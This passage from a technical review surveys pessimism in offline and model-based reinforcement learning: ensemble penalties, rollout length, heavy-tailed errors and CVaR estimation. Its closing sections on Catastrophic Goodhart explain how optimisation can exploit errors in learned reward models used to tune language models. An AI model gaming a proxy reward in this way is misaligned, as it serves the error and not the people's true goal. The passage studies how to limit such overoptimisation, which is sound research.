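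Cetin and Celiktutan adjust the penalty's weight throughout training. They assume that the critics' predictions for stored actions are unbiased on average, and compare them with the estimates computed from the current policy's actions. They raise the weight if these estimates are too high on average and lower it if they are too low. In their measurements, the bias varied between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds, so no fixed weight would have removed it. Their agent keeps collecting new data, which helps to correct the critics, but an offline agent doesn't have this correction.

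*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) presents a method that sets the multiplier by choosing how many critics to take into account. The paper first points out that SAC-N can be more pessimistic than any of its critics. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One critic values them at 10 and 4, and another at 4 and 10. Both critics value the policy at 7, but SAC-N values it at 4 because it takes the minimum separately for each action.

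Their alternative treats the critics' predictions for all actions as points in space and draws an ellipsoid around their mean, just large enough to contain 90% of them. The policy's score is its lowest value anywhere in the ellipsoid, which works out as

Score = mean − radius × spread of the policy's value

This is an LCB in which the radius plays the role of k. On a scale where a reference policy scores 100, the method scored 97 on the smallest datasets for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and SAC-N scored 69. With a hundred times as much data, they scored 104 and 98.

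On the smallest datasets for two simpler tasks, covering 90% of the critics also worked slightly better than covering all of them (scores of 90 against 89, and 60 against 55). Chenreddy and Delage suggest that this keeps a few outlying critics from making the estimate too pessimistic. In LunarLander, a single network that produces many predictions from random inputs did about as well as the ensemble and used less computation.

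Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, calibrates the spread against prediction errors on held-out data. The method trains a small ensemble to predict the value of each state. For each held-out step, it compares the predicted value with the reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. It then takes a high quantile q of these errors and computes

u = s/q

If u is above 1, the members disagree by more than this typical upper level of error. Since s and q both scale with the rewards, u has no units. UNIQ uses u to set how optimistic the value estimate is in each state. Separately, it subtracts κ × s from the values used in training.

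UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it builds on, and 92.9 for EDAC. UNIQ used about 250 megabytes of memory, compared with an estimated 2,500 for EDAC. It worked better with three members than with five, and Upadhyay attributes this to greater disagreement in the larger ensemble, which increases the penalty.

The tests of individual components are less convincing because they used only one random seed. On one Hopper dataset, the full method scored 59.3 in these tests but 101.6 in the main results. Removing the division by q lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1, which suggests that the scale of the spread matters. κ = 0 beat κ = 1 on both tasks that Upadhyay cites to argue that no single κ suits every task, scoring 58.1 against 13.7 on Hopper and 82.5 against 77.4 on Walker2d. Those results favour leaving out the direct penalty on the spread, at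 least when the method already uses disagreement to adjust its optimism.

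## Long horizons and pessimism at each step

A longer plan gives the members more steps on which to disagree. How much this lowers the plan's score depends on when the planner combines their predictions. With per-step pessimism, the planner applies the aggregation rule at every step of a rollout and adds up the results, as MOPO does with its penalised rewards. With whole-plan pessimism, it adds up each member's rewards and then applies the rule once to the returns, as in the tables for plans A to D.

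### A hundred small disagreements

Suppose a plan has H = 100 steps and the members' reward predictions have a spread of 0.1 at every step. An LCB with k = 1 subtracts 0.1 per step, for a total penalty of 10.

The spread of the return is also 10 if each member errs the same way throughout. A member that underestimates friction, for example, might overrate every step by 0.1 and so overrate the whole plan by 10. But if each member's errors are independent from step to step, they mostly cancel. The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance of the return is 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the spread is 1. In general,

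spread of the return = 0.1 × √(H × [1 + (H − 1) × ρ])

where ρ is the correlation between a member's errors at any two steps. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises the spread from 1 to 3.3.

The same happens with the minimum of five members. If their predictions at each step follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest is on average 0.116 below the mean. Taking the minimum at every step subtracts 11.6 in total. Taking the minimum once, over the five returns, subtracts 1.2 if the errors are independent across steps and 11.6 if they persist. The next table adds the other two rules, with CVaR computed for a large ensemble.

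| Points subtracted | At every step | Once, independent errors | Once, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB (k = 1) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Worst of five members | 11.6 | 1.2 | 11.6 |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 9.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| Variance penalty (w = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |

Applying the LCB, the worst-member rule or CVaR at each step always amounts to assuming that errors persist. If the plan grows from 100 to 400 steps, the LCB's summed penalties quadruple to 40, but with independent errors the spread of the return only doubles to 2. Summing the variance penalty over steps is correct for independent errors, but when errors persist it omits 99% of the penalty over 100 steps.

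Per-step pessimism can penalise a plan even when all members agree on its return. Suppose one member predicts a reward of 10 at the first step and 0 at the second, while another predicts 0 and then 10. They disagree only about timing, so whole-plan pessimism subtracts nothing. But the minimum at each step is 0, so the plan scores 0. An LCB with k = 1 gives the same score, because the mean and the spread are both 5 at each step. Both per-step rules score the plan as if no reward ever arrived, which neither member predicts. The per-step minimum takes its value from a different member at each step, just as the rectangular opponent in a robust Markov decision process can switch models between states.

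Per-step pessimism is still convenient because it turns caution into an ordinary reward that any learning algorithm can use. It also covers the worst case, in which the errors at individual steps all point in the same direction. MOPO's proof adds up the errors to allow for this case.

When ensemble members disagree about states, their errors tend to persist. If one member predicts that a robot falls at step 3, all its later rewards will differ from those of members that predict the robot is still walking.

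### Keeping one member for the whole rollout

The planner has to run each rollout inside a single ensemble member to measure the spread of the return. Some methods, including 1R2R and one variant of PETS, instead draw a new member at every step.

Suppose again that each member errs by the same amount at every step, with a spread of 0.1 across members. If each 100-step rollout keeps one member, the returns have a spread of 10. If the planner draws a new member at each step, every rollout mixes optimistic and pessimistic members. Its total error is the sum of 100 independent draws, so the spread of the returns is only 1. Redrawing would also give 1 if each member's errors were independent across steps, and summing per-step penalties would give 10 in both cases. Of the three methods, only keeping one member per rollout gives a spread that depends on whether the errors persist.

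Redrawing also makes disagreement look like randomness. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* that averaging the transition probabilities of several deterministic models gives a model with random transitions.

Ni and colleagues use the same ensemble member throughout each rollout because their agent treats the true model as unknown but fixed. The agent can then use the first steps of an episode to infer which model it is in, and adapt. This would not work if the model changed at every step, because the early steps would not show which model applied later.

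### Propagating variance through time

Many learning algorithms never run a complete rollout. They compute the value of a state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state, a relation known as the Bellman equation. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a similar equation for uncertainty:

u(s) = ν(s) + E[u(s′)]

Here ν(s) is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state, and E averages over the next state s′. The solution u(s) is an upper limit on the variance of the state's value. An LCB can then subtract k × √u, taking the square root once, after adding up the variances. In the example with 100 independent errors, u and its square root are both 1.

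O'Donoghue and colleagues use two actions to show the effect of adding up standard deviations. One action leads to a single reward with variance σ², and the other to a chain of H rewards that each have variance σ²/H. The two returns are equally uncertain, but the sum of standard deviations is √H times as large for the chain. In a simulation with ten steps, an agent that used this sum as an exploration bonus took much longer to learn that the single reward was better. A cautious planner that subtracted the sum would make the opposite mistake and avoid long plans even if they were somewhat better.

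O'Donoghue and colleagues also used their equation for exploration. On 51 of 57 Atari games, it improved on a standard learner that explores by taking random actions.

Luis and colleagues replaced the upper limit with an equation for the exact variance. They average the models' transition probabilities and compute the variance of the next state's mean value under this average. They then subtract the variance due to the environment's randomness, averaged over the models. In a small example with four possible models, the exact variance at the starting state was 15.7, while the best earlier upper limit was 21.3. That limit equals the exact variance when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

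The exact result requires uncertainty about different states to be independent. This is a natural assumption for a table with a separate entry for each state. But a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an ensemble member that underestimates friction in one place will probably do so in others. If each of 100 steps has a spread of 0.1 and the errors persist throughout, adding up variances gives a total spread of 1 when the true spread is 10. When there is enough compute to run complete rollouts in every member, it is better to measure the spread of their returns directly.

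### Static and dynamic risk

CVaR raises a further problem, because the fraction α can refer to different sets of outcomes. Static CVaR averages the worst fraction α of complete returns. Dynamic CVaR applies the rule again at every step. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) writes it in nested form, where R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards at successive steps:

CVaR[R₀ + γ × CVaR[R₁ + γ × CVaR[R₂ + …]]]

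Each inner CVaR depends on what has happened up to that point.

Static CVaR can be time-inconsistent. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time-consistent if its remaining part is still optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent gets 30 or has to choose between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 8 or 20 with equal probability. With α = 0.5, the worst half of all outcomes is the half in which the agent has to choose. The average of that half is 14 with the gamble and 10 without, so the agent plans to gamble. If the coin lands badly and the agent replans with the same α, the gamble's CVaR is only 8, so the agent takes the certain 10.

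This matters for sampling planners because they replan after every action. They may choose an action now because it allows a risky action later, then reject the risky action when they replan. The worst-member rule can cause similar reversals, because the worst member for the whole plan may not be the worst for the remaining steps.

One remedy is to adjust α after each outcome. In the example, the agent should use α = 1 after the bad coin flip, because every outcome still possible belongs to the original worst half. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes this precommitted approach, in which every later decision follows the risk preference chosen at the start. The planner must then track the current α as well as the state of the environment.

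Dynamic CVaR avoids the inconsistency. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) applies nested risk measures to uncertainty about the model for this reason, and because they let the agent work backwards from later stages. According to the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the best policy then depends only on the current state.

Nesting has a drawback because its caution compounds. In the dual form of CVaR, an opponent can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 1/α. With nesting, the opponent can do this at every step, so a path of H steps can receive up to α^(−H) times its true probability. This factor is 1,024 for α = 0.5 and ten steps, and about 38,000 even for α = 0.9 after 100 steps.

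Suppose each of 100 steps adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. Static CVaR with α = 0.5 scores the plan at about −0.8. Dynamic CVaR with the same α counts only the worse result at every step and scores it at −10, although the chance of that total is less than one in 10³⁰. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, an agent using nested CVaR with α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

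The exponential score behind the variance penalty has neither problem. Without discounting, the exponential of the return is the product of the exponentials of the individual rewards, so scoring step by step from the end gives the same result as scoring the whole return once. This holds as long as each step uses probabilities conditioned on what has happened so far.

### Taking the lower bound before or after propagation

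The order of operations also matters for ensembles of critics. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared two ways of training them. A critic learns by fitting targets, each of which is a reward plus the discounted value predicted for the next state and action. With independent targets, each critic uses its own prediction:

target for critic i = r + γ × Q(i)

With shared targets, all critics fit the same pessimistic value:

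target for every critic = r + γ × (mean of Q − spread of Q)

With both independent and shared targets, the policy maximises an LCB over the trained critics. Independent targets propagate each critic's values through time and apply the LCB afterwards, while shared targets apply it at every step. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that most earlier methods used shared targets.

Their theorem describes both versions for infinitely wide networks that differ only in their starting weights. Let e be the error that a critic's starting weights leave in its predictions after it has fitted the data once. Let C be a matrix that describes how strongly the value at each data point affects the prediction at each next state and action. Repeated training then propagates errors through

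B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

The average prediction without pessimism is the same in both versions, but the penalties differ:

Independent targets: penalty = spread of (B × e)

Shared targets: penalty = B × (spread of e)

Suppose the prediction for one state and action depends on two independent errors, each with a spread of 1. If both have a weight of 1 in B, the penalty is √2, or about 1.4, with independent targets and 2 with shared targets. The shared-target penalty is too large because it adds the spreads. But B can contain negative weights, because raising a network's prediction at one point can lower it at another. With weights of 1 and −2, the penalty is √5, or about 2.2, with independent targets and 1 − 2 = −1 with shared targets. A negative penalty rewards uncertainty, which cannot happen with independent targets because their penalty is a spread, and a spread cannot be negative.

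Ghasemipour and colleagues checked whether this can happen with simple linear critics. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with random rewards and 25 random transitions, and excluded those in which training would diverge. States and actions had 30 dimensions each, so the critics had to extrapolate heavily from few examples. In 221 runs, the shared-target penalty became a bonus for at least one next state and action in the data. The fault is therefore easy to produce, but the simulations don't measure how often it affects trained neural networks.

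The fault did not appear in another test, in which an agent moved steadily right along a line and the data had a gap in the middle. Uncertainty should be high to the left of the gap, because the agent still has to cross it, and low to the right. Independent targets produced this pattern, and shared targets gave nearly the same lower bound. The test also showed a limit of the theorem, because the pattern faded as networks of the type it describes became very wide. The pattern survived in wide networks with a different parameterisation, which lets them learn features from the data.

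MSG, the method that came out of this work, trains each critic on its own targets. Its LCB uses k = 4 or k = 8, far larger than the 1 or 2 one might choose based on the normal distribution. In some tasks it also needs an extra term that lowers the value of actions outside the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this term useful when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, or when small deviations could be harmful, as with Hopper and Walker2d.

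MSG's clearest success was on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and gets a reward only near the goal. The next table gives average scores for two datasets per maze size. IQL, like CQL, does not use a world model.

| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSG, 64 critics | 90 | 89 | 72 |
| MSG, 4 critics | 88 | 83 | 53 |
| IQL | 75 | 71 | 44 |
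| CQL | 79 | 57 | 15 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues changed only the targets, the shared LCB and the shared minimum both failed completely on the medium and large mazes, whether with 4 critics or 64. The versions differ by two lines of code, so this is strong evidence that the order of operations matters when rewards are distant.

On the locomotion tasks, the shared LCB did worse than a single critic. With 4 critics, the shared minimum matched MSG, but with 64 its performance dropped on 7 of 12 datasets. But SAC-N also uses a shared minimum, and it did well on these robots with up to 500 critics. So shared targets can work, at least when the data are close to good behaviour.

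On RL Unplugged, another offline benchmark, MSG matched or beat the best earlier methods on every task except humanoid running, using networks about a sixtieth of the size. Ghasemipour and colleagues report results with the best settings for each task, which they chose by testing in the environment. They also tried more efficient ensembles whose members share most of their weights, but these were unreliable on AntMaze.

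### States at the edge of reach

Per-step penalties may also work for a different reason from the one their designers gave. MOPO and similar methods use rollouts of only a few steps, because model errors accumulate, and rely on a critic to estimate the return after that. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged. With no model error, all the penalties became zero. The methods failed completely in most environments, although removing model error should have improved their performance.

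Sims and colleagues trace the failure to states that a rollout can reach only at its last step. Suppose the data cover the first 10 metres of a corridor and the robot moves at most 1 metre per step. With five-step rollouts, it can reach the 15-metre mark only on the last step. The critic's value for that position is used in a training target, but the agent never takes an action from there, so nothing corrects the value if it is wrong. The policy shifts towards whatever the critic values too highly, and the error spreads back to earlier states. Sims and colleagues also observed that agents seemed to seek out these edge-of-reach states.

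Model exploitation could not explain the failure. On one Walker2d dataset, the critic's values would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. In a simple test environment, correcting only the values of the edge-of-reach states fixed the problem.

Penalties for model disagreement apparently discouraged the agent from visiting these states, which tend to lie far from the data. But as world models improve, the ensemble's members agree more and the penalties shrink, while the critic's values at the end of short rollouts remain untrained. Sims and colleagues therefore apply pessimism to the values themselves, using an ensemble of critics, and their method still works when the model is perfect.

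A sampling planner that scores a complete plan only by its predicted rewards does not have this problem. A planner that also adds a critic's estimate at the end of each rollout can have it if the critic learned from short rollouts.

### The case for long rollouts without pessimism

Ni and colleagues build on this argument but conclude that if the problem comes from values at the end of short rollouts, longer rollouts should reduce it without any pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over 100 world models. Its policy remembers the whole episode, so it can adapt to what it observes.

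The NEUBAY paper first illustrates the drawback of pessimism with two slot machines, or arms. Arm 0 pays 1 with probability 0.5. The data contain only pulls of arm 0, and the ensemble's disagreement is about ten times larger for arm 1. A large enough penalty on disagreement makes the agent choose arm 0 forever, even if arm 1 almost always pays. NEUBAY's agent has 100 pulls, so it can try arm 1 briefly and then keep whichever arm seems better. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when arm 1 was worse, and clearly more when arm 1 was much better. If all payout probabilities for arm 1 are equally likely, always pulling the better arm earns 62.5 on average over 100 pulls, compared with 50 for arm 0.

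The example assumes that a bad pull loses the agent very little reward. If a failure on arm 1 instead ended the episode, trying arm 1 once and then returning to arm 0 would be worth only about 25, because half the time the agent would lose all its remaining pulls. The case against pessimism is therefore strongest when the agent can recover from its mistakes.

The argument about overestimation uses the formula for the value of a rollout with H steps:

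value = discounted rewards over H steps + γ^H × estimated value of the last state

Suppose the critic overrates the last state by 50 points and γ = 0.99. After 5 steps, this still adds 48 points to the estimate. After 64 steps it adds 26, and after 512 steps only 0.3. But a longer rollout makes the estimate depend more on the predicted rewards, so the model has to stay accurate for longer. This is difficult because prediction errors usually accumulate. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) reports the same problem in models of networks of agents and tools.

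NEUBAY uses two safeguards against accumulating errors. Layer normalisation inside each model limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions for HalfCheetah diverged after about ten steps. NEUBAY also stops a rollout when the members' disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. It then uses the critic's estimate from that point and, unlike MOReL, adds no penalty. This stopping rule fails if a rollout's error grows while disagreement shrinks.

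The resulting rollouts were unusually long. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried stopping rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, or subtracting λ times the disagreement from the reward at each step. They divided the disagreement by its average in the data, so the penalty on a typical step is λ. The table gives average scores, leaving out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero in AntMaze and in Adroit, where a robot manipulates objects.

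| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Earlier stopping | λ = 0.04 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 22.5 | 79.8 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 16.7 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 1.9 | 33.7 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 32.7 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Stopping rollouts earlier often led to severely overestimated values, as the argument predicts. These results show that an agent without penalties needs long rollouts. Penalties can still be useful, since other methods combine them successfully with short rollouts.

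Ni and colleagues attribute the drop in AntMaze scores to the poor quality of the data. Another possible reason is that small per-step penalties accumulate. At λ = 0.04, the penalties over a hundred typical steps add up to 4 points, which would outweigh a single reward of 1 at the goal unless the rewards were rescaled.

Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY's results depended on the data's coverage. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage. Of the 15 datasets with medium quality but narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 and clearly fell short on 10. Its average score was a new best on 7 datasets, although only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset and reported the best results.

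Conservative methods still have higher averages than NEUBAY on all four benchmarks. The best one scored 73.3 on NeoRL, compared with 64.7 for NEUBAY. On Adroit and AntMaze, the best conservative methods with a world model scored 28.1 and 64.9, while NEUBAY scored 21.1 and 28.8 with all tasks included. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning accurate models from narrow data.

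Adding a penalty to NEUBAY helped a great deal on some datasets. On Hopper data from a moderately skilled policy, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, close to the best method's 110.8. It also helped on random Hopper data and on one Adroit dataset, but each dataset needed a different λ. The risk of falling doesn't fully explain why the penalty helped on some datasets, because Walker2d can fall too, yet NEUBAY set a new best score of 106.4 on the corresponding Walker2d data without any penalty.

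Adaptation during an episode matters less for locomotion than the slot-machine example suggests. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the score dropped only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose slightly on NeoRL. On AntMaze it fell from 43.2 to 1.3, presumably because the agent has to work out the layout of the maze during the episode.

Long rollouts and pessimism can also work together. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that runs rollouts for the full length of an episode and adds an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could hurt when the penalty was light. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that longer rollouts work well with larger penalties.

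## Heavy-tailed errors

Most of the calculations so far have assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The Pareto distribution is a standard example. If its minimum is 1 and its tail index is 2, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x², so one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. A normal variable exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 normal draws with 10,000 heavy-tailed ones. The normal draws span less than 10, while the heavy-tailed draws include values around 400.

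Long rollouts are a plausible source of heavy tails. If each step multiplies the existing error by a random factor, the logarithm of the error is a sum of many random terms, so it is roughly normal. The error is then roughly lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. If the steps are independent and the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 0.2, then after 100 steps about one rollout in a hundred has an error more than 100 times the median.

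If an ensemble member wrongly predicts a huge gain for a plan, the planner's search is likely to find that plan. A member that predicts a disaster may also be wrong, but it may be the only one that has learned about a real danger, and the prediction alone isn't enough to tell which. If the planner has other good plans, heeding a false warning usually does little harm, whereas ignoring a true one can be very harmful.

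### One member that departs from the rest

Suppose N − 1 members predict the same return for a plan and the last member predicts x more. The mean rises by x/N. The last member's prediction is x(N − 1)/N above the new mean and the others are x/N below it, so the variance is x²(N − 1)/N². If the last member predicts x less instead, the variance is the same but the mean falls by x/N. The scores change as follows, with CVaR computed over the members' averages.

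| Rule | One member predicts x more | One member predicts x less |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +x/N | −x/N |
| LCB | x(1 − k√(N − 1))/N | −x(1 + k√(N − 1))/N |
| Variance penalty | x/N − wx²(N − 1)/N² | −x/N − wx²(N − 1)/N² |
| Worst member | 0 | −x |
| CVaR | 0 if α ≤ 1 − 1/N | −x/(αN) if αN ≥ 1 |

For five members, with k = 1, w = 0.25 and α = 0.4, this gives:

| Rule | 10 more | 10 less | 100 more | 100 less |
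|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2 | −2 | +20 | −20 |
| LCB | −2 | −6 | −20 | −60 |
| Variance penalty | −2 | −6 | −380 | −420 |
| Worst member | 0 | −10 | 0 | −100 |
| CVaR | 0 | −5 | 0 | −50 |

Plan D is the case in the first column, and plan C is the case in the second.

With five members, the LCB resists a false gain only when k is above 0.5, but it is then no longer monotone. Below 0.5, one member's overestimate raises the score, so the search can exploit it. At exactly 0.5, a lone overestimate has no effect, as with the worst-member rule.

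The variance penalty penalizes large false gains much more heavily than small ones. At w = 0.25, an overestimate of less than 5 points by a single member still raises a plan's score, but one of 100 points lowers it by 380. This prevents the planner from exploiting large errors, but it also lets one badly wrong member rule out a good plan by overrating it.

Under most rules, a single low prediction has less effect in a larger ensemble. With 100 members, one prediction 100 points below the rest lowers the LCB by 11 and CVaR by 2.5, but it lowers the worst-member score by the full 100.

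### Adding members when losses follow a Pareto distribution

Now suppose that each member predicts a loss for the plan, and that these losses are independent draws from a Pareto distribution with tail index 2 and mean 2. The next table shows the expected loss under two rules.

| Members | Worst member | CVaR (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 56.1 | 6.3 |

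The worst loss grows roughly as √(πN), so it more than quadruples when the ensemble grows from 5 to 100 members, whereas with normal errors it would only about double. CVaR settles at 6.3 because a tenth of losses exceed 3.16, and those losses average twice that.

The standard deviation of a finite ensemble is always finite, but it tends to keep growing as members are added, with no finite limit, and it jumps whenever a member predicts an exceptional loss. No fixed k or w can therefore correspond to a stable level of caution. Yoo and Woo's method also assumes finite variances, and it uses the largest standard deviation that any of its critics predicts.

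Even a finite variance can be hard to estimate. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the noise in a variance estimate depends on the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean. A Pareto distribution has a finite fourth moment only if its tail index is above 4.

False warnings also become more common as the ensemble grows. If each member wrongly predicts a disaster for 1% of good plans, independently of the others, then 5% of good plans get a false warning from at least one member of a five-member ensemble. With 100 members, this rises to 63%, and the worst-member rule would reject most good plans.

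### Estimating CVaR from a few extreme returns

The limit of 6.3 is useful only if the planner can estimate it. With 100 sampled returns and α = 0.1, the estimate is the average of the ten largest losses. In the Pareto example, these add up to 62.5 on average, and the largest contributes 17.7 of that. A single loss above 63 adds more than 6.3 to the estimate, and 2.5% of sets of 100 returns contain one. With 1,000 returns, a loss must exceed 632 to have the same effect, and 0.25% of sets contain one, so ten times as many rollouts make this error only ten times rarer.

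Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020) prove in *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* that, for a Pareto distribution with tail index a, the probability that the ordinary CVaR estimate is too high by a given amount falls no faster than 1/n^(a − 1), where n is the number of samples. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) show in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* that this probability falls exponentially for light-tailed distributions.

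Estimating CVaR accurately takes far more samples than planners use. According to *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020), estimating it to within a relative error ε with confidence 1 − δ takes on the order of 1/(αδε²) samples. For α = 0.1, a 10% error and 95% confidence, that is 20,000 samples before any constant factor, while PETS used 20 rollouts per plan.

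A planner only needs to rank its options correctly, but heavy tails can also upset the ranking. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) construct two options, one of which has the better true CVaR. With n observations, adding or removing one can reverse the choice with a probability of at least order n^(1 − p), apart from logarithmic factors, where p is between 1 and 2 and is the highest power of the loss with a finite average. For p = 1.5, the probability falls no faster than about 1/√n.

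*Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) fits a curve to the tail instead of averaging the few values in it. The curve's formula describes the tails of many distributions above a high threshold. The estimate then depends on how well that formula fits losses larger than any in the sample.

### Searching many plans for a false gain

Averaging protects much less against heavy-tailed errors than against normal ones. A normal error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 draws, while the average of five such errors exceeds that level about once in 10¹¹. For Pareto errors with tail index 2, averaging five members makes a very large error only about five times rarer, because one extreme prediction can raise the mean by itself.

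Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) draw the same contrast in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. One overrating member can mislead a planner that uses the mean, while the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the plan. The LCB and CVaR fall in between. If j members overrate a plan by x and the others agree, the LCB changes by

x × [j − k√(j(N − j))]/N

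With k = 1, this is positive only if more than half the members overrate the plan. CVaR with α = 0.4 uses the lowest two of five predictions, so it rises only if at least four members overrate the plan.

Suppose each of five members independently has a 1% chance of overrating any given plan by the same large amount. The last column shows the probability that these errors raise the score of at least one plan in a search of 300.

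| Rule | Members needed | Chance per plan | Chance in 300 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 4.9% | almost 100% |
| LCB (k = 1) | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 4 | 1 in 20 million | 0.0015% |
| Worst member | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000003% |

The variance penalty with w = 0.25 also needs all five members if the overestimate is above 20 points.

Nearly all of this protection depends on the members' errors being independent. Suppose that whenever one member overrates a plan, each of the others has a 50% chance of doing so too. All five then overrate one plan in 1,600, and the chance of at least one such plan among 300 rises to 17%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies choosing the best of many language-model answers, cites earlier evidence that ensembles reduce exploitation of a learned reward but do not eliminate it.

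Search can favour bad options even when all scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a case where correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. As the number of candidates grows, the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the highest-scoring correct one. If correct answers average 1.5 points more, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this happens at about 90 candidates.

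### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors in the training of language models. Developers often tune a model to maximise a reward that another network has learned from human judgements, minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the tuned model's probability distribution differs from the original model's. The learned reward U is the sum of the true utility V and an error X.

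By the first theorem, the KL penalty cannot limit U if U is heavy-tailed under the original model. A policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To raise the average reward by about c or more, the policy can raise the probability that U exceeds a high threshold t to c/t. The divergence is then roughly (c/t) × ln[1/P(U > t)], which shrinks to zero as t grows.

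In the Pareto example, one reward in a million exceeds 1,000. Raising this share to 1% adds 20 to the average reward at a divergence of 0.08. Raising the probability of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ also adds 20, but at a divergence of only 0.00015. If the reward were normal, that divergence could raise its average by less than 0.02 standard deviations. When V is light-tailed, the true utility of these policies ends up no higher than the original model's.

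The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. Another of their results is closer to how sampling planners work, because it is about selecting options whose U is at least t. If X and V are independent, V has a finite mean, and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true utility of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as t rises.

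Suppose the true utility V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X follows the Pareto distribution above. Options with U of at least 10 then have an average V of about 0.2, and those with U of at least 100 average 0.02. If X were normal with the same standard deviation as V, options with U of at least 10 would have an average V of about 5.

If errors are independent of V and sufficiently light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, stronger selection instead raises true utility without limit. Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are normal but occur only for options with V between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high U mostly picks those options, so true utility stays at or below about 1.

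Tests of two open reward models found little evidence of heavy tails. On tens of thousands of random or generated texts, most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed. In a separate search for texts with unusually high rewards, using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and world models may have different tails from reward models.

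Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, and distinguishes cases where further optimisation is useless from those where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true goal, and gives an example where further optimisation is harmful. In this example, the true goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and large errors tend to occur where it is low. If the error has a tail index of 2, options with a measured value above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001.

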